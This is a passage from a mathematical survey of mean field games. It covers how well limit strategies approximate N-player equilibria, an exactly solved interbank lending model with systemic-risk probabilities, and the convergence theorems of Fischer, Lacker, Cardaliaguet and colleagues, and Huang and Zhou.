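Each player has a starting position and a fixed label, each set to −1 or +1 by an independent fair coin toss. A player chooses a speed between −1 and 1, but a drag reduces it. The drag equals the absolute value of the average label among the players still in the game, capped at 1/4. A player leaves if its position at time $t$ reaches $1 + e^{t-1}$, and the game ends at time 2.

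A player who starts at +1 and moves up at full speed without drag is at $1 + t$ at time $t$. This path touches the boundary only at $t = 1$, at position 2, and stays below it at all other times. Any drag before $t = 1$ makes the player miss the boundary.

In the limit game, the average label is 0 and there is no drag. Each player incurs a cost of 1 per unit of time, plus a final cost of $1 + tx/12$ if its game ends at time $t$ and position $x$. Players who start at +1 head for the boundary, because leaving at time 1 costs a total of $1 + 1 + 2/12 \approx 2.17$, while the best alternative, moving down throughout and ending at −1, costs $2 + 1 - 2/12 \approx 2.83$.

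If N is odd, the labels cannot cancel exactly, so there is always some drag and nobody can leave. A player that heads for the boundary misses it and is still in the game at time 1, near position 2. Even if it then moves down as fast as possible, it ends near +1 with a loss of about 3.17. Moving down from the start would have reduced this loss by at least a third, and that gain does not shrink as N grows. If N is even, the labels can cancel exactly, but the probability that they do tends to zero as N grows.

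Step 3 of the proof fails here. The average label and the player's position are both close to their limits, but a tiny change in position moves the exit from time 1 to time 2 and makes the total cost jump. Campi and Fischer point out that without a boundary, the approximation holds even when there is no noise, by a general result of Lacker's.

Noise also restores the approximation when players leave the game at a boundary. Campi and Fischer prove that the error tends to zero if individual noise moves the state in every direction and the limit strategy depends continuously on the state. A noisy path that touches the boundary almost surely crosses it, so a slight shift in the path rarely changes the exit time by much. Campi, Ghio and Livieri (2019), in *N-player games and mean-field games with smooth dependence on past absorptions*, extend the result to games in which the share of players who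 have left affects how the remaining players' states move, as past defaults might affect surviving banks.

The noise must still be large enough for the given number of players. In the counterexample, the drag shifts a player's position at time 1 by about $0.8/\sqrt N$, and noise hides this shift only if $\sigma$ is much larger than the shift. With $\sigma = 0.01$, this condition requires far more than 10,000 players.

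## A bank-lending game solved exactly for every number of players

The theorems on approximate equilibria don't give values for their constants, so we can't use them to calculate how many players are enough in a particular game. We can calculate this for the bank-lending game of Carmona, Fouque and Sun, because that game has an exact solution for every N.

The solution is easiest to find in terms of bank i's gap from the average, $Z^i = \bar X - X^i$. As before, lending among the banks closes this gap at the rate $a$, and the bank borrows from the central bank at the rate $\alpha^i$. It pays $\tfrac12(\alpha^i)^2 - q\,\alpha^i Z^i + \tfrac{\kappa}{2}(Z^i)^2$ per unit of time and $\tfrac{c}{2}(Z^i)^2$ at the end. Reserves enter this cost only through the gap, so the bank needs to track one number, which moves according to

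$$dZ^i_t = \Big[-aZ^i_t - \Big(1-\frac1N\Big)\alpha^i_t + \frac1N\sum_{j\ne i}\alpha^j_t\Big]dt + \text{noise} .$$

The factor 1 − 1/N appears because a unit of borrowing raises the bank's own reserve by one and the average by 1/N.

### The feedback rule and the equation for η

Let $y$ be the rise in bank i's expected future cost per unit of extra gap. Because the dynamics are linear and the costs are quadratic, a natural guess is $y = \eta_t Z^i$, where $\eta$ depends only on time. The guess works, and the equilibrium follows in four steps.

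1. One more unit of borrowing costs $\alpha^i - qZ^i$ directly and closes the gap by 1 − 1/N, which saves $(1-1/N)y$. At the optimum these are equal, so
$$\alpha^i = \Big[q + \Big(1-\frac1N\Big)\eta_t\Big](\bar X_t - X^i_t) .$$
Call the square bracket $k$.
2. The gaps sum to zero across banks. If every bank uses this rule, the borrowing rates also sum to zero, and each gap closes at the rate $a + k$, apart from noise.
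3. An extra unit of gap adds $\kappa Z^i - q\alpha^i$ to the cost per unit of time. It also shrinks at some rate $r$ even if bank i does nothing about it. The marginal cost $y$ therefore changes at the expected rate $ry - (\kappa Z^i - q\alpha^i)$.
4. Putting $y = \eta Z^i$ and $\alpha^i = kZ^i$ into this gives
$$\frac{d\eta}{dt} = (a+k+r)\,\eta + qk - \kappa , \qquad \eta_T = c .$$

The rate $r$ depends on the kind of strategy. Open-loop plans don't react to reserves, so only ordinary interbank lending shrinks the extra gap, and $r = a$. Closed-loop rules do react. If bank i falls one unit further below the average, the other banks' gaps together fall by one unit, and their rules make them borrow $k$ less in total. This pulls the average down by $k/N$ per unit of time, so $r = a + k/N$. Substituting for $k$ and $r$ gives

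$$\text{open-loop:}\quad \frac{d\eta}{dt} = 2\Big(a+q-\frac{q}{2N}\Big)\eta + \Big(1-\frac1N\Big)\eta^2 - (\kappa-q^2) ,$$

$$\text{closed-loop:}\quad \frac{d\eta}{dt} = 2(a+q)\,\eta + \Big(1-\frac1{N^2}\Big)\eta^2 - (\kappa-q^2) .$$

Both equations are Riccati equations, in which the unknown appears squared on the right, and both have explicit solutions. The condition $q^2 \le \kappa$ keeps the cost convex.

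Carmona and colleagues omit the term $q/2N$ from the open-loop equation. They insert the banks' equilibrium borrowing before working out the marginal cost of a gap, which lets the other banks react to the average through $q$, although banks following open-loop plans cannot react. Li-Hsien Sun, one of Carmona's two coauthors, gives the corrected equation in *Systemic Risk Illustrated* (2014). *Deep Fictitious Play for Stochastic Differential Games* (2019) uses the corrected equation and checks that the resulting strategy is a best response. A later survey by Carmona has $q/N$ in place of $q/2N$. The differences vanish as $N$ goes to infinity, but they affect the numbers below for small $N$.

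Borrowing is proportional to the gap in both equilibria but, as Carmona stresses, the open-loop equilibrium is not an equilibrium in closed-loop strategies. Its formula describes the banks' planned borrowing as long as no bank deviates. If the banks adopted the formula as a rule for reacting to reserves, each bank could rely on the others' reactions and would gain by borrowing a little less.

### The limit problem in three steps

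The mean field game should give the same equation with the 1/N terms removed. We can check this with the three-step recipe.

1. Fix a path $m(t)$ for the average reserve. With common noise, the path may depend on past common shocks.
2. Solve the representative bank's problem. Its gap is now $Z = m - X$. The bank's borrowing does not move $m$, so a unit of borrowing closes the gap by a full unit and the best rate is $\alpha = qZ + y$. As in the open-loop case, $r = a$.
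3. Require consistency, which means that the gaps average zero across the population. The average borrowing rate then equals the average of $y$, which we can call $\bar y$, and step 3 of the earlier derivation reduces to $d\bar y/dt = (a+q)\bar y$. At the final date $y = cZ$, so $\bar y_T = 0$. A quantity that grows in proportion to itself and ends at zero must be zero throughout. Average borrowing is therefore zero, and $m$ moves only with common shocks.

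Trying $y = \eta Z$ again, now with $k = q + \eta$, leads to

$$\frac{d\eta}{dt} = 2(a+q)\,\eta + \eta^2 - (\kappa - q^2) , \qquad \eta_T = c ,$$

which is what both finite equations become as N grows. General theorems on whether exact equilibria converge have to do without such formulas.

### How fast the error falls

In equilibrium, each bank's reserve moves towards the average at the rate $A = a + k$. The outcome is the same as if the banks lent only to one another, at the rate $A$ instead of $a$, and the central bank merely passed deposits from some banks to others that borrow.

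When the final date is far off, $\eta$ is nearly constant, and we can find it by setting $d\eta/dt = 0$. Take $a = q = 1$ and $\kappa = 10$. In the limit,

$$A = \sqrt{(a+q)^2 + \kappa - q^2} = \sqrt{13} \approx 3.606 ,$$

so the game more than triples the rate of lending. "Far off" is not very demanding here. With $c = 0$, $\eta$ is already at 97% of its long-run value half a unit of time before the end.

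| N | Open-loop rate | Limit minus open-loop | Closed-loop rate | Limit minus closed-loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.000 | 0.606 | 2.852 | 0.753 |
| 10 | 3.500 | 0.106 | 3.448 | 0.157 |
| 100 | 3.595 | 0.010 | 3.590 | 0.016 |
| 1,000 | 3.605 | 0.001 | 3.604 | 0.002 |

Ten times as many banks cut the error to about a tenth. For ten banks, the limit overstates the lending rate by 3% relative to the open-loop equilibrium and by 5% relative to the closed-loop one. (The open-loop equation as Carmona and colleagues print it would give 3.479 for ten banks and 3.593 for a hundred.)

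The two equilibria merge as the number of banks grows because they differ only in the term $k/N$, the speed at which the other banks' reactions close a bank's gap. With ten banks this speed is about 0.24, so a bank that falls behind can rely partly on the others to close its gap, which is why the closed-loop rate is lower. With a thousand banks the speed is 0.003, and knowing how the others would react makes almost no difference.

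Most of the closed-loop error comes from the bank's own weight in the average. N enters the closed-loop equation for $\eta$ only through $1/N^2$, so the long-run solution is nearly the same for ten banks (1.609) as in the limit (1.606). Taking $\eta$ from the limit but keeping the factor 1 − 1/N in the borrowing rule gives an estimated rate of 3.445 for ten banks and reduces the error from 0.157 to 0.003. An analyst who needs more accuracy at moderate N can sometimes get it with a small correction like this.

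A 5% error in the lending rate raises a bank's cost very little. Suppose all ten banks use the limit rule $\alpha^i = 2.606\,(\bar X - X^i)$ over a long horizon, with $\sigma = 1$ and no common noise. If only one bank switches to its best response, it lowers the coefficient to 2.44 and reduces its cost by 0.0017 per unit of time, or 0.23%. With 100 banks, the reduction is 0.000018, about a hundredth as much. The gain from deviating is thus of order $1/N^2$, as in the pollution game.

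Because the game has an exact solution, researchers also use it to test numerical methods for games that lack one. *Deep Fictitious Play for Stochastic Differential Games* trains a separate neural network for each bank, and each network repeatedly learns a best response to the other banks' latest strategies. After ten rounds, the largest relative error in any bank's cost was 1.15% with five banks and 2.95% with 24. The 24-bank run took 12 hours on eight graphics processors. In *Convergence of fictitious play for fully coupled FBSDEs*, Andersson, Andersson and Ljung (2026) use the game with 2 and 20 banks to check a convergence proof for a procedure of this type.

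### When the average itself reaches default

The limit does much worse at estimating how likely the banking system is to fail as a whole, which is the question that motivated the model. A bank defaults when its log-reserve falls to a level $D$, but it keeps borrowing and lending afterwards. Carmona and colleagues define a systemic event as the average log-reserve falling to $D$ before the final date.

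The borrowing rates sum to zero, so the average moves only with noise. If all banks start at zero, it is a Brownian motion with the standard deviation found earlier for banks that neither borrow nor lend. A Brownian path that has reached $D$ is equally likely to end above or below it. The probability of reaching $D$ by time T is therefore twice the probability of ending below it:

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{\sigma\sqrt{T}\,\sqrt{\rho^2+(1-\rho^2)/N}}\right) ,$$

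where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $\rho$ is again the weight of the common noise. With $\sigma = T = 1$ and $D = -0.7$, this gives the following probabilities.

| N | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7% | 22% |
| 20 | 0.17% | 19% |
| 100 | 0.0000000003% | 17% |
| limit | 0 | 16% |

Without common noise, the limit game has no systemic events. This is practically true for a hundred banks, but with ten banks the chance of a systemic event is 2.7%. The probability falls roughly like $e^{-D^2N/2\sigma^2T}$, so in a large system each additional bank cuts it by about 22%. *From the master equation to mean field game limit theory* (2018) proves exponential estimates of this kind for the exact equilibria of a much wider class of games.

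The formula does not contain $a$, $q$, $\kappa$ or $c$. With ten banks, the game raises the lending rate from 1 to about 3.5, but the chance of a systemic event stays at 2.7%. Lending protects a single unlucky bank because the others make up its losses, but it cannot help when the banks have bad luck on average.

Faster lending also means that more of the banks default in a systemic event. Carmona and colleagues simulated ten banks 10,000 times without the central bank. Without lending between banks, each bank defaulted with a probability of about one half, and usually about five did. With $a = 10$, most runs had no defaults, but in a small share of them nearly every bank defaulted. With $a = 100$, the banks stay so close to the average that they fail almost together. In the limit, the average stays at zero and a bank with $a = 100$ has a chance of less than one in $10^{18}$ of reaching −0.7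 by time 1, so using the limit for ten such banks would miss the risk that they fail together.

The banks' costs don't reflect any of this, because they depend only on gaps. Common shocks leave every gap unchanged, so $\rho$ does not affect the borrowing rule. It does affect expected cost, which is proportional to $1 - \rho^2$ if the banks start with equal reserves. Raising $\rho$ from 0 to 0.5 then lowers expected cost by a quarter, even though the probability of a systemic event with ten banks rises from 2.7% to 22%. A small gain from deviating is therefore not evidence that the limit describes systemic risk well.

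The probability of collapse also depends on how the banks carry out the limit strategy. In the limit without common noise, the average is always zero, so a rule that responds to $\bar X - X^i$ is the same as one that responds to $0 - X^i$. With finitely many banks the rules differ, although both give approximate equilibria when N is large. Carmona and colleagues use the first, which requires the central bank to publish the average. Under the second, the borrowing rates no longer sum to zero, and the central bank puts money into the system whenever the average is low. With the long-run value of $\eta$, this pulls the average back towards zero at speed 2.6. For ten banks, the probability of a systemic event by time 1 then falls from 2.7% to less than 1 in 50,000.

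These probabilities illustrate the approximation and are not estimates for real banks. Carmona calls the model "very naive", partly because borrowers never have to repay their debts. The model also gives every bank the same weight, whereas regulators single out a few institutions whose failure alone could endanger the economy.

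## Whether exact equilibria of the finite game approach the limit

The theorem on approximate equilibria applies a strategy from the limit to the finite game. The *convergence problem*, conversely, is to determine what a sequence of exact equilibria, one for each N, approaches as N grows. Solving it would show which equilibria of the finite game a mean field game can describe, as Fischer (2014) points out in *On the connection between symmetric N-player games and mean field games*.

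### Strategies that change with N

The coupling argument does not apply directly, because an exact equilibrium has a different rule for each N. With closed-loop strategies, that rule comes from N coupled value equations, and Cardaliaguet and colleagues describe a complete lack of estimates on the solutions of these equations. The rules might become steeper as N grows and magnify random errors in the average as fast as averaging reduces them.

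In some equilibria, individual randomness does not average out as the number of players grows. Suppose that N players, with N odd and at least 3, each choose an action $a$ between −1 and 1 and receive $a\bar a$, where $\bar a$ is the average action. Everyone choosing 1 and everyone choosing −1 are both equilibria. Now suppose each player first tosses a fair coin in view of everyone, and all players choose 1 if most coins show heads and −1 otherwise. This is also an exact equilibrium for every such N. Although the only randomness comes from the players' individual coins, the average action is 1 or −1 with equal probability, however many players there are.

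For about a decade after Lasry and Lions introduced mean field games, mathematicians could solve the convergence problem only in special cases, such as linear-quadratic games with explicit solutions. Two general methods then appeared. One extracts convergent subsequences from equilibria of the finite games, and the other compares the value functions of the finite games with those of the limit.

### The compactness method

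Take an equilibrium for each N, in open-loop strategies. The compactness method has three steps.

1. For each N, record the empirical distribution of the players' states, controls and noise. If the controls and starting states are not too spread out, these random distributions stay in a nearly compact set, so some subsequence of them converges.
2. Show that the states in the limit still follow the game's dynamics, with the limit population path in place of the empirical one.
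3. Show that the limit strategy is optimal. If another strategy $\beta$ did better against the limit path, give $\beta$ to a single player in each finite game. With open-loop strategies nobody reacts, and one player moves the population by only about 1/N. For large N, $\beta$ would therefore do better in the finite game too, which contradicts equilibrium.

The first step in the proofs uses *relaxed controls*, which give a probability distribution over actions at each moment. They are needed because a control that switches between −1 and 1 ever faster has no ordinary function as its limit. Its limit as a relaxed control puts probability one half on each of −1 and 1.

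Fischer carried out this programme for games on a finite time horizon, including games with no noise. The third step required the population's limit path to be deterministic. This holds if the players' strategies are independent and identically distributed for each N, but exact equilibria of that kind do not always exist. Approximate equilibria of that kind do exist, at least when actions and coefficients are bounded. The coin-toss equilibrium does not have a deterministic limit because its average stays random.

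### Weak mean-field equilibria

Lacker's 2014 paper removes the condition by enlarging the set of solutions to the limit problem. In a *weak mean-field equilibrium*, the population path $\mu$ may be random even without common noise. It is independent of the representative agent's own starting state and noise. The agent observes the path as it unfolds and may react to it, and the consistency condition becomes

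$$\mu_t = \text{Law}\left(X^*_t \mid \mu_s,\ s\le t\right) \quad\text{for every } t .$$

A *strong* mean-field equilibrium is the usual kind, with a deterministic path when there is no common noise.

The coin tosses show where the extra randomness comes from. The correlation between one player's coin and the majority is about $0.8/\sqrt N$, or 0.008 with 10,000 players. In the limit, the majority is therefore independent of any one player's coin, and the representative agent faces it as a shock common to all players. Economists might call this aggregate uncertainty, to distinguish it from aggregate shocks from outside the game.

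In a one-shot game, a weak equilibrium is only a randomisation among strong ones. In a dynamic game it can be more than that, because players may have to act before they learn what the population will do. For example, the coin-toss game can be given an earlier stage, before the tosses, in which each player chooses a level of preparation $b$ between −1 and 1. Each player later incurs a penalty of $\tfrac12(b-\bar a)^2$ for having prepared for the wrong average.

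If the path is deterministic, players know $\bar a$ in advance and set $b = \bar a$. The strong equilibria of the limit game then have $b = \bar a$ equal to 1, −1 or 0. If the coins determine the path, players don't know $\bar a$ when they prepare, so they choose $b = 0$, and everyone then moves to 1 or to −1. This too is an exact equilibrium of the finite game, but neither of its two possible paths is a strong equilibrium, because a player who had known that the population would go to 1 would have chosen $b = 1$.

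Lacker gives an example of this in continuous time and proves a general theorem. If a sequence of approximate open-loop equilibria has errors that vanish as N grows, then the limit of every convergent subsequence is a weak equilibrium. Conversely, every weak equilibrium is the limit of some such sequence. The theorem covers common noise, strategies that use full information about everyone's noise, and players who use different strategies. However, the approximate equilibria that the proof constructs need not be simple or symmetric.

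The theorem requires costs to grow faster with the size of the control than with the size of the state. This excludes some linear-quadratic games, including the bank game, where costs are quadratic in both.

### When other players react

The third step of the method is harder with closed-loop strategies, because the other players react when player 1 switches to $\beta$. For approximate equilibria, we could bound this reaction because they all used the limit rule. Here they use the rules of the $N$-player equilibrium, which could in principle all respond sharply to player 1 and so let player 1 move the whole population.

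*On the convergence of closed-loop Nash equilibria to the mean field game* (Lacker, 2018) overcomes this by showing that, in an averaged sense, only a few players can be so influential at once. Similarly, if N independent coin tosses determine a quantity, the squares of its correlations with the individual tosses add up to at most 1, so at most 100 tosses can have a correlation of 0.1 or more with it, even if there are a million. Because the equilibrium condition holds for every player, the proof can average over possible deviators, most of whom have little influence.

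As with open-loop strategies, every convergent subsequence of closed-loop equilibria converges to a weak mean-field equilibrium. If there is only one weak mean-field equilibrium, as under the monotonicity condition, the whole sequence converges to it. Under a convexity assumption, the theorem also covers players who react to the full history of everyone's states.

This result covers a narrower class of games. Lacker assumes that the dynamics and payoffs are bounded, that actions lie in a compact convex set, that individual noise moves each player's state in every direction, and that there is no common noise. The converse is also weaker. Under reasonable assumptions, every strong equilibrium is the limit of approximate closed-loop equilibria, but Lacker left open when this holds for weak equilibria.

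### The master equation

The compactness method gives no rate of convergence. Cardaliaguet and colleagues obtain one by comparing value functions. Let $U(t,x,\mu)$ be the expected future cost of a player with state $x$ at time $t$, when the population has distribution $\mu$ and everyone follows the mean-field equilibrium from then on. We compute $U$ by solving the mean field game starting from $\mu$ at time $t$ and taking the representative agent's value at $x$. $U$ is well defined only if the equilibrium is unique.

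Suppose that a player's state is one number, which moves at the speed $\alpha$ apart from individual noise of size $\sigma$. The running cost is $\ell(x,\alpha) + F(x,\mu)$ and the final cost is $g(x,\mu)$. Then $U$ satisfies the *master equation*:

$$-\partial_t U = \min_\alpha\{\ell(x,\alpha)+\alpha\,\partial_x U\} + F(x,\mu) + \tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\partial_{xx}U + \int\Big[\alpha^*(t,y,\mu)\,\partial_\mu U(t,x,\mu,y) + \tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\partial_y\partial_\mu U(t,x,\mu,y)\Big]\mu(dy) .$$

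Here $\alpha^*$ is the best control, and $\partial_\mu U(t,x,\mu,y)$ is the effect on $U$ of slightly moving the players at $y$, per unit of their share in the population. The terms before the integral form the usual value equation for one player, and the integral adds the effect of everyone else's movement. The master equation covers every possible distribution, whereas the backward and forward equations follow one population path.

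The proof of convergence treats $U$ as a candidate solution of the finite game.

1. Insert the limit into the finite game. Let $\mu^{-i}$ be the empirical distribution of player i's rivals, and set $u^i = U(t,x^i,\mu^{-i})$. Each rival has weight 1/(N − 1), so
$$\partial_k u^i = \frac{1}{N-1}\,\partial_\mu U(t,x^i,\mu^{-i},x^k) .$$
In player i's value equation, the sum of these effects over all rivals becomes the integral in the master equation.
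2. Bound the *residual*, the amount by which $u^i$ fails to solve the finite game's equation. It has two sources. The second derivatives $\partial_{kk}u^i$ contain an extra term of order $1/N^2$ for each rival, which adds up to order 1/N. Player k also responds to $\mu^{-k}$ rather than $\mu^{-i}$, and these distributions differ in only one player. The residual is therefore at most $C/N$.
3. Compare $u^i$ with the true value function $v^i$ along the finite game's equilibrium paths. They agree at the final date, so a difference can build up only through the residual and through differences in the players' controls. Individual noise helps to bound the latter, because it carries the players through many nearby states. Two functions that nearly agree along such paths must also have similar slopes, and the slopes determine the controls. Grönwall's inequality then gives
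$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\left|v^i(t,x^1,\dots,x^N) - U(t,x^i,\mu^N)\right| \le \frac{C}{N} ,$$
where $\mu^N$ is the empirical distribution of all N players.

We can check the residual by hand in the bank game without common noise, although this game lies outside the paper's assumptions. The limit value depends on the distribution only through its mean $m$:

$$U = \tfrac12\eta_t\,(m-x)^2 + \chi_t ,$$

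where $\eta$ solves the limit Riccati equation and $\chi$ is the expected cost of future noise. If we replace $m$ with the actual average $\bar x$ and insert the result into the equation for N banks, the two sides differ by

$$\frac{\sigma^2\eta_t}{2N} - \frac{\eta_t^2\,(\bar x-x^i)^2}{2N^2} .$$

The larger term arises because a bank's own shock also moves the average slightly, which makes the resulting gap smaller. With the earlier parameters ($a = q = \sigma = 1$ and $\kappa = 10$), a bank's long-run cost per unit of time in the exact closed-loop equilibrium is 0.724 with ten banks and 0.795 with a hundred, compared with 0.803 in the limit. The error falls from 0.079 to 0.008, consistent with the 1/N rate.

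Cardaliaguet and colleagues also compare the players' paths with conditionally independent copies of the representative agent, but their bound is only of order $N^{-1/(d+8)}$, where $d$ is again the number of state variables per player. Even with $d = 1$, cutting the bound to a tenth takes a billion times as many players. The slow rate comes entirely from the sampling error in the empirical distribution over the whole period. The players' equilibrium paths are within $C/N$ of the paths they would follow if all $N$ used the controls derived from $U$.

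The hard part is proving that the master equation has a smooth solution. Cardaliaguet and colleagues do this, with and without common noise, for states on a circle or its higher-dimensional version, which avoids difficulties at boundaries and at infinity. They assume that players affect one another only through costs, which are smooth in the state and the distribution and satisfy the monotonicity condition. Monotonicity is unnecessary if the time horizon is short. The comparison of value functions needs only a smooth $U$ and Lipschitz conditions, not monotonicity.

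| Result | Strategies | What it needs | What the equilibria approach | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer | open-loop | a deterministic limit path | a strong equilibrium | none |
| Lacker, 2014 | open-loop | control costs that dominate for large controls | weak equilibria | none |
| Lacker, 2018 | closed-loop | bounded coefficients, individual noise, no common noise | weak equilibria | none |
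| Cardaliaguet and colleagues | closed-loop | a smooth solution of the master equation | the unique equilibrium | 1/N for values |

For most applied models, the choice between the methods depends on uniqueness. If the limit problem has several solutions, the master-equation argument does not apply, but the compactness method still restricts the possible limits of the finite equilibria. If the solution is unique and $U$ is smooth, the master equation gives much more information, and Lacker notes that later work used it to derive a central limit theorem for the population's fluctuations and error bounds at each $N$.

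### A limit solution without finite equilibria behind it

These theorems assume that the finite games have equilibria. For linear-quadratic games, Huang and Zhou (2019), in *Linear Quadratic Mean Field Games*, give a necessary and sufficient condition for equilibria to exist for all large N in closed-loop strategies that are linear in the states, with suitably bounded coefficients. They call the existence of such equilibria *asymptotic solvability*.

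Take a game in which each player has one state variable:

$$dX^i_t = (AX^i_t + G\bar X_t + \alpha^i_t)\,dt + \text{noise} ,$$

with the running cost $Q(X^i_t - \Gamma\bar X_t - h)^2 + (\alpha^i_t)^2$ and the final cost $Q_f(X^i_T - h)^2$. Player i's value function is quadratic. By symmetry, its second-order part is

$$\Pi_1 (x^i)^2 + 2\Pi_2\, x^i\sum_{j\ne i}x^j + \Pi_3\Big(\sum_{j\ne i}x^j\Big)^2 .$$

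A single rival matters little, so $\Pi_2$ is of order 1/N and $\Pi_3$ of order $1/N^2$. If we simply let N go to infinity, both vanish and we lose the rivals' joint effect. Huang and Zhou therefore rescale the coefficients and study $\Lambda_1 = \Pi_1$, $\Lambda_2 = N\Pi_2$ and $\Lambda_3 = N^2\Pi_3$. In the limit, the first two satisfy

$$\frac{d\Lambda_1}{dt} = \Lambda_1^2 - 2A\Lambda_1 - Q , \qquad \Lambda_1(T) = Q_f ,$$

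$$\frac{d\Lambda_2}{dt} = 2\Lambda_1\Lambda_2 + \Lambda_2^2 - (2A+G)\Lambda_2 - G\Lambda_1 + Q\Gamma , \qquad \Lambda_2(T) = 0 .$$

The equation for $\Lambda_1$ always has a solution, and once $\Lambda_1$ and $\Lambda_2$ are known, the equation for $\Lambda_3$ is linear. Solvability therefore depends on $\Lambda_2$, which measures how strongly a player's control responds to the average. The games are asymptotically solvable if and only if $\Lambda_2$ stays finite from 0 to T. In that case, the rescaled coefficients of the finite games are within order 1/N of their limits.

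Asymptotic solvability implies that the limit problem has exactly one solution, but the converse fails. In Huang and Zhou's counterexample, $A = -1/4$, $G = 4/5$, $Q = 1/16$ and $\Gamma = 4/3$. Each player's state tends to move toward the average, and each player wants to be further out than the average. With $Q_f \approx 0.104$, $\Lambda_1$ is constant and $\Lambda_2$ has an explicit solution, which becomes infinite about 33.59 units of time before the final date. The results for $h = 1$ are as follows.

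| Horizon T | Finite games for large N | Limit problem |
|---|---|---|
| below 33.59 | solvable | one solution |
| 33.59 | not asymptotically solvable | infinitely many solutions if the average starts at −0.395, otherwise none |
| 35 | not asymptotically solvable | one solution |

A closed-loop equilibrium has to specify what players do at every time and from every combination of states. When T = 35, there are 33.59 units of time left at time 1.41, and from then on the limit problem has a solution only if the average is exactly −0.395, so no linear rule can cover the other cases. The mean field game still has a solution because it requires only one path from one starting point, and that path passes through −0.395 at exactly time 1.41.

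Huang and Zhou prove that a "gain" condition like the one Huang, Malhamé and Caines used implies asymptotic solvability, if it makes the best-response map shrink the distance between any two population paths. The mismatch therefore cannot occur under such a condition. In Huang and Zhou's example with T = 35, the limit problem has a unique solution even though the condition fails.

Switching to open-loop strategies does not help either. *Open-Loop and Closed-Loop Strategies for Linear Quadratic Mean Field Games* (Liang, Wang and Zhang, 2025) compares the two kinds of strategy when the open-loop equilibrium also has a linear representation in the states. The equilibria differ for finite N, as they did in the bank game, but they have the same condition for asymptotic solvability and the same limit strategy. Lacker, however, mentions an explicitly solvable game with singular interactions in which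 open-loop and closed-loop equilibria have different limits.

### Rates for controls, volatility and private information

In many economic models, players affect one another through their actions as well as their states, as the investors selling shares did through their average trading rate. Players may also choose how much risk to take, which means that they control the size of the noise. Bayraktar and Horikawa (2026), in *Quantitative convergence rates for extended mean field games with volatility control*, allow both, including control over exposure to common noise. For open-loop equilibria, they prove that

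$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\mathbb{E}\int_0^T|\alpha^{N,i}_t-\alpha^i_t|^2\,dt \le \frac CN ,$$

where $\alpha^{N,i}$ is player i's equilibrium control in the finite game and $\alpha^i$ is the control of a copy of the representative agent with the same noise.

The proof extends the coupling argument to equations that run backward in time. In an open-loop equilibrium, each player's best control depends on the marginal value of their state, which satisfies a backward equation. Bayraktar and Horikawa couple the states and the marginal values with those of the copies. Earlier proofs of this kind for games where players interact through their controls needed a short horizon or a strong pull in the dynamics. Bayraktar and Horikawa instead use a monotonicity condition on the whole system, which works for any horizon. They also assume that the dynamics and costs depend smoothly on the distribution, so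 the convergence rate does not depend on the number of state variables.

The bank game suggests that this rate is the best possible for such a comparison. With 100 banks and the earlier parameters, a bank's long-run borrowing rate typically differs from its copy's by about 0.10, roughly a tenth of the borrowing rate's usual size. Nearly all of this difference comes from random movements in the average. The mean squared difference is of order 1/N, so the typical difference is of order 1/√N, even though the borrowing rule is within order 1/N of its limit.

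In *Distributed Equilibria for N-Player Differential Games with Interaction through Controls*, Lam and Mészáros (2026) study players who each see only their own state. Each player's control directly determines the speed of their own state, and the other players affect only that player's costs. The states are therefore exactly independent for every N, so the law of large numbers applies even though the strategies change with N. Under a related monotonicity condition, Lam and Mészáros prove that the finite game has exactly one equilibrium of this kind, even if the players differ from one another.

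In the symmetric game, suppose the starting states are drawn from the limit's starting distribution and have few extreme values. The mean squared error in states and controls is then at most of order $N^{-1/2}$ for $d < 4$ and $N^{-2/d}$ for $d > 4$. The error in the value functions is at most of order $N^{-1/4}$ for $d < 4$ and $N^{-1/d}$ for $d > 4$. These rates are slower than Bayraktar and Horikawa's because they include the sampling error of the whole distribution, but the theorem also covers games with no noise. If there is no noise and the starting states are fixed, seeing only their own states does not restrict the players, since each can work out where the others will be. The equilibria are then the same as the open-loop ones.

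## When the limit problem has more than one solution

The convergence rates in the previous section mostly depend on the limit problem having a single solution. Lasry and Lions gave the best-known condition that guarantees this. When that condition fails, there may be several mean-field equilibria, and the exact equilibria of the finite games may approach only some of them.

### The monotonicity condition

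Suppose that the population affects a player only through a running cost $F(x,\mu)$ and a final cost $g(x,\mu)$, where $x$ is the player's own state and $\mu$ is the population's distribution. The *monotonicity condition* requires that, for any two distributions $\mu$ and $\mu'$,

$$\int \big[F(x,\mu)-F(x,\mu')\big]\,(\mu-\mu')(dx) \ge 0 ,$$

and likewise for $g$. The difference $\mu-\mu'$ is positive at states where $\mu$ has more players. Roughly, then, states must become more expensive when more players occupy them. Cardaliaguet and colleagues interpret this as players disliking congested areas.

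The position game with a crowding cost of $\mu(x)$ satisfies the condition, because the integral is $\int(\mu-\mu')^2dx$. If the cost is instead $-xm$, where $m$ is the average state, players want to be on the same side of zero as the average. The integral is then $-(m-m')^2$, and the condition fails.

Uniqueness follows from comparing two equilibria, with strategies $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ and population paths $\mu$ and $\mu'$. Let $J(\alpha;\mu)$ be the cost of $\alpha$ against the path $\mu$.

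1. Each strategy is a best response to its own path, so $J(\alpha;\mu)\le J(\alpha';\mu)$ and $J(\alpha';\mu')\le J(\alpha;\mu')$.
2. Adding these inequalities and rearranging gives
$$\big[J(\alpha;\mu)-J(\alpha;\mu')\big]-\big[J(\alpha';\mu)-J(\alpha';\mu')\big]\le 0 .$$
3. Within each bracket the strategy is the same, so the control costs cancel and only the changes in $F$ and $g$ remain. By consistency, the state has distribution $\mu_t$ under $\alpha$ and $\mu'_t$ under $\alpha'$. The left side therefore equals the integral in the monotonicity condition, added up over time, plus the same integral for $g$ at the final date.
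4. Monotonicity makes this sum at least zero, so it must be exactly zero, and both inequalities in step 1 are equalities. Hence $\alpha'$ is also a best response to $\mu$. If best responses are unique, the two strategies coincide, and so do the two paths.

The condition is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary. In the one-shot game where a player's loss is half the squared distance from $b+\lambda m$, the integral is $-\lambda(m-m')^2$, so the condition holds only if $\lambda\le 0$. It therefore holds at $\lambda=-2$, where repeated best response diverged, and fails at $\lambda=0.5$, although the consistent average is unique there too. The bank-lending game also violates the condition, because banks want to be near the average, yet its limit problem has one solution.

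Cardaliaguet and colleagues note that, under Lipschitz conditions, the solution is also unique when the horizon is short. Players then have little time to move, so a change in the path they expect has little effect on the path they produce. This case resembles the one-shot game with $\lambda$ close to zero.

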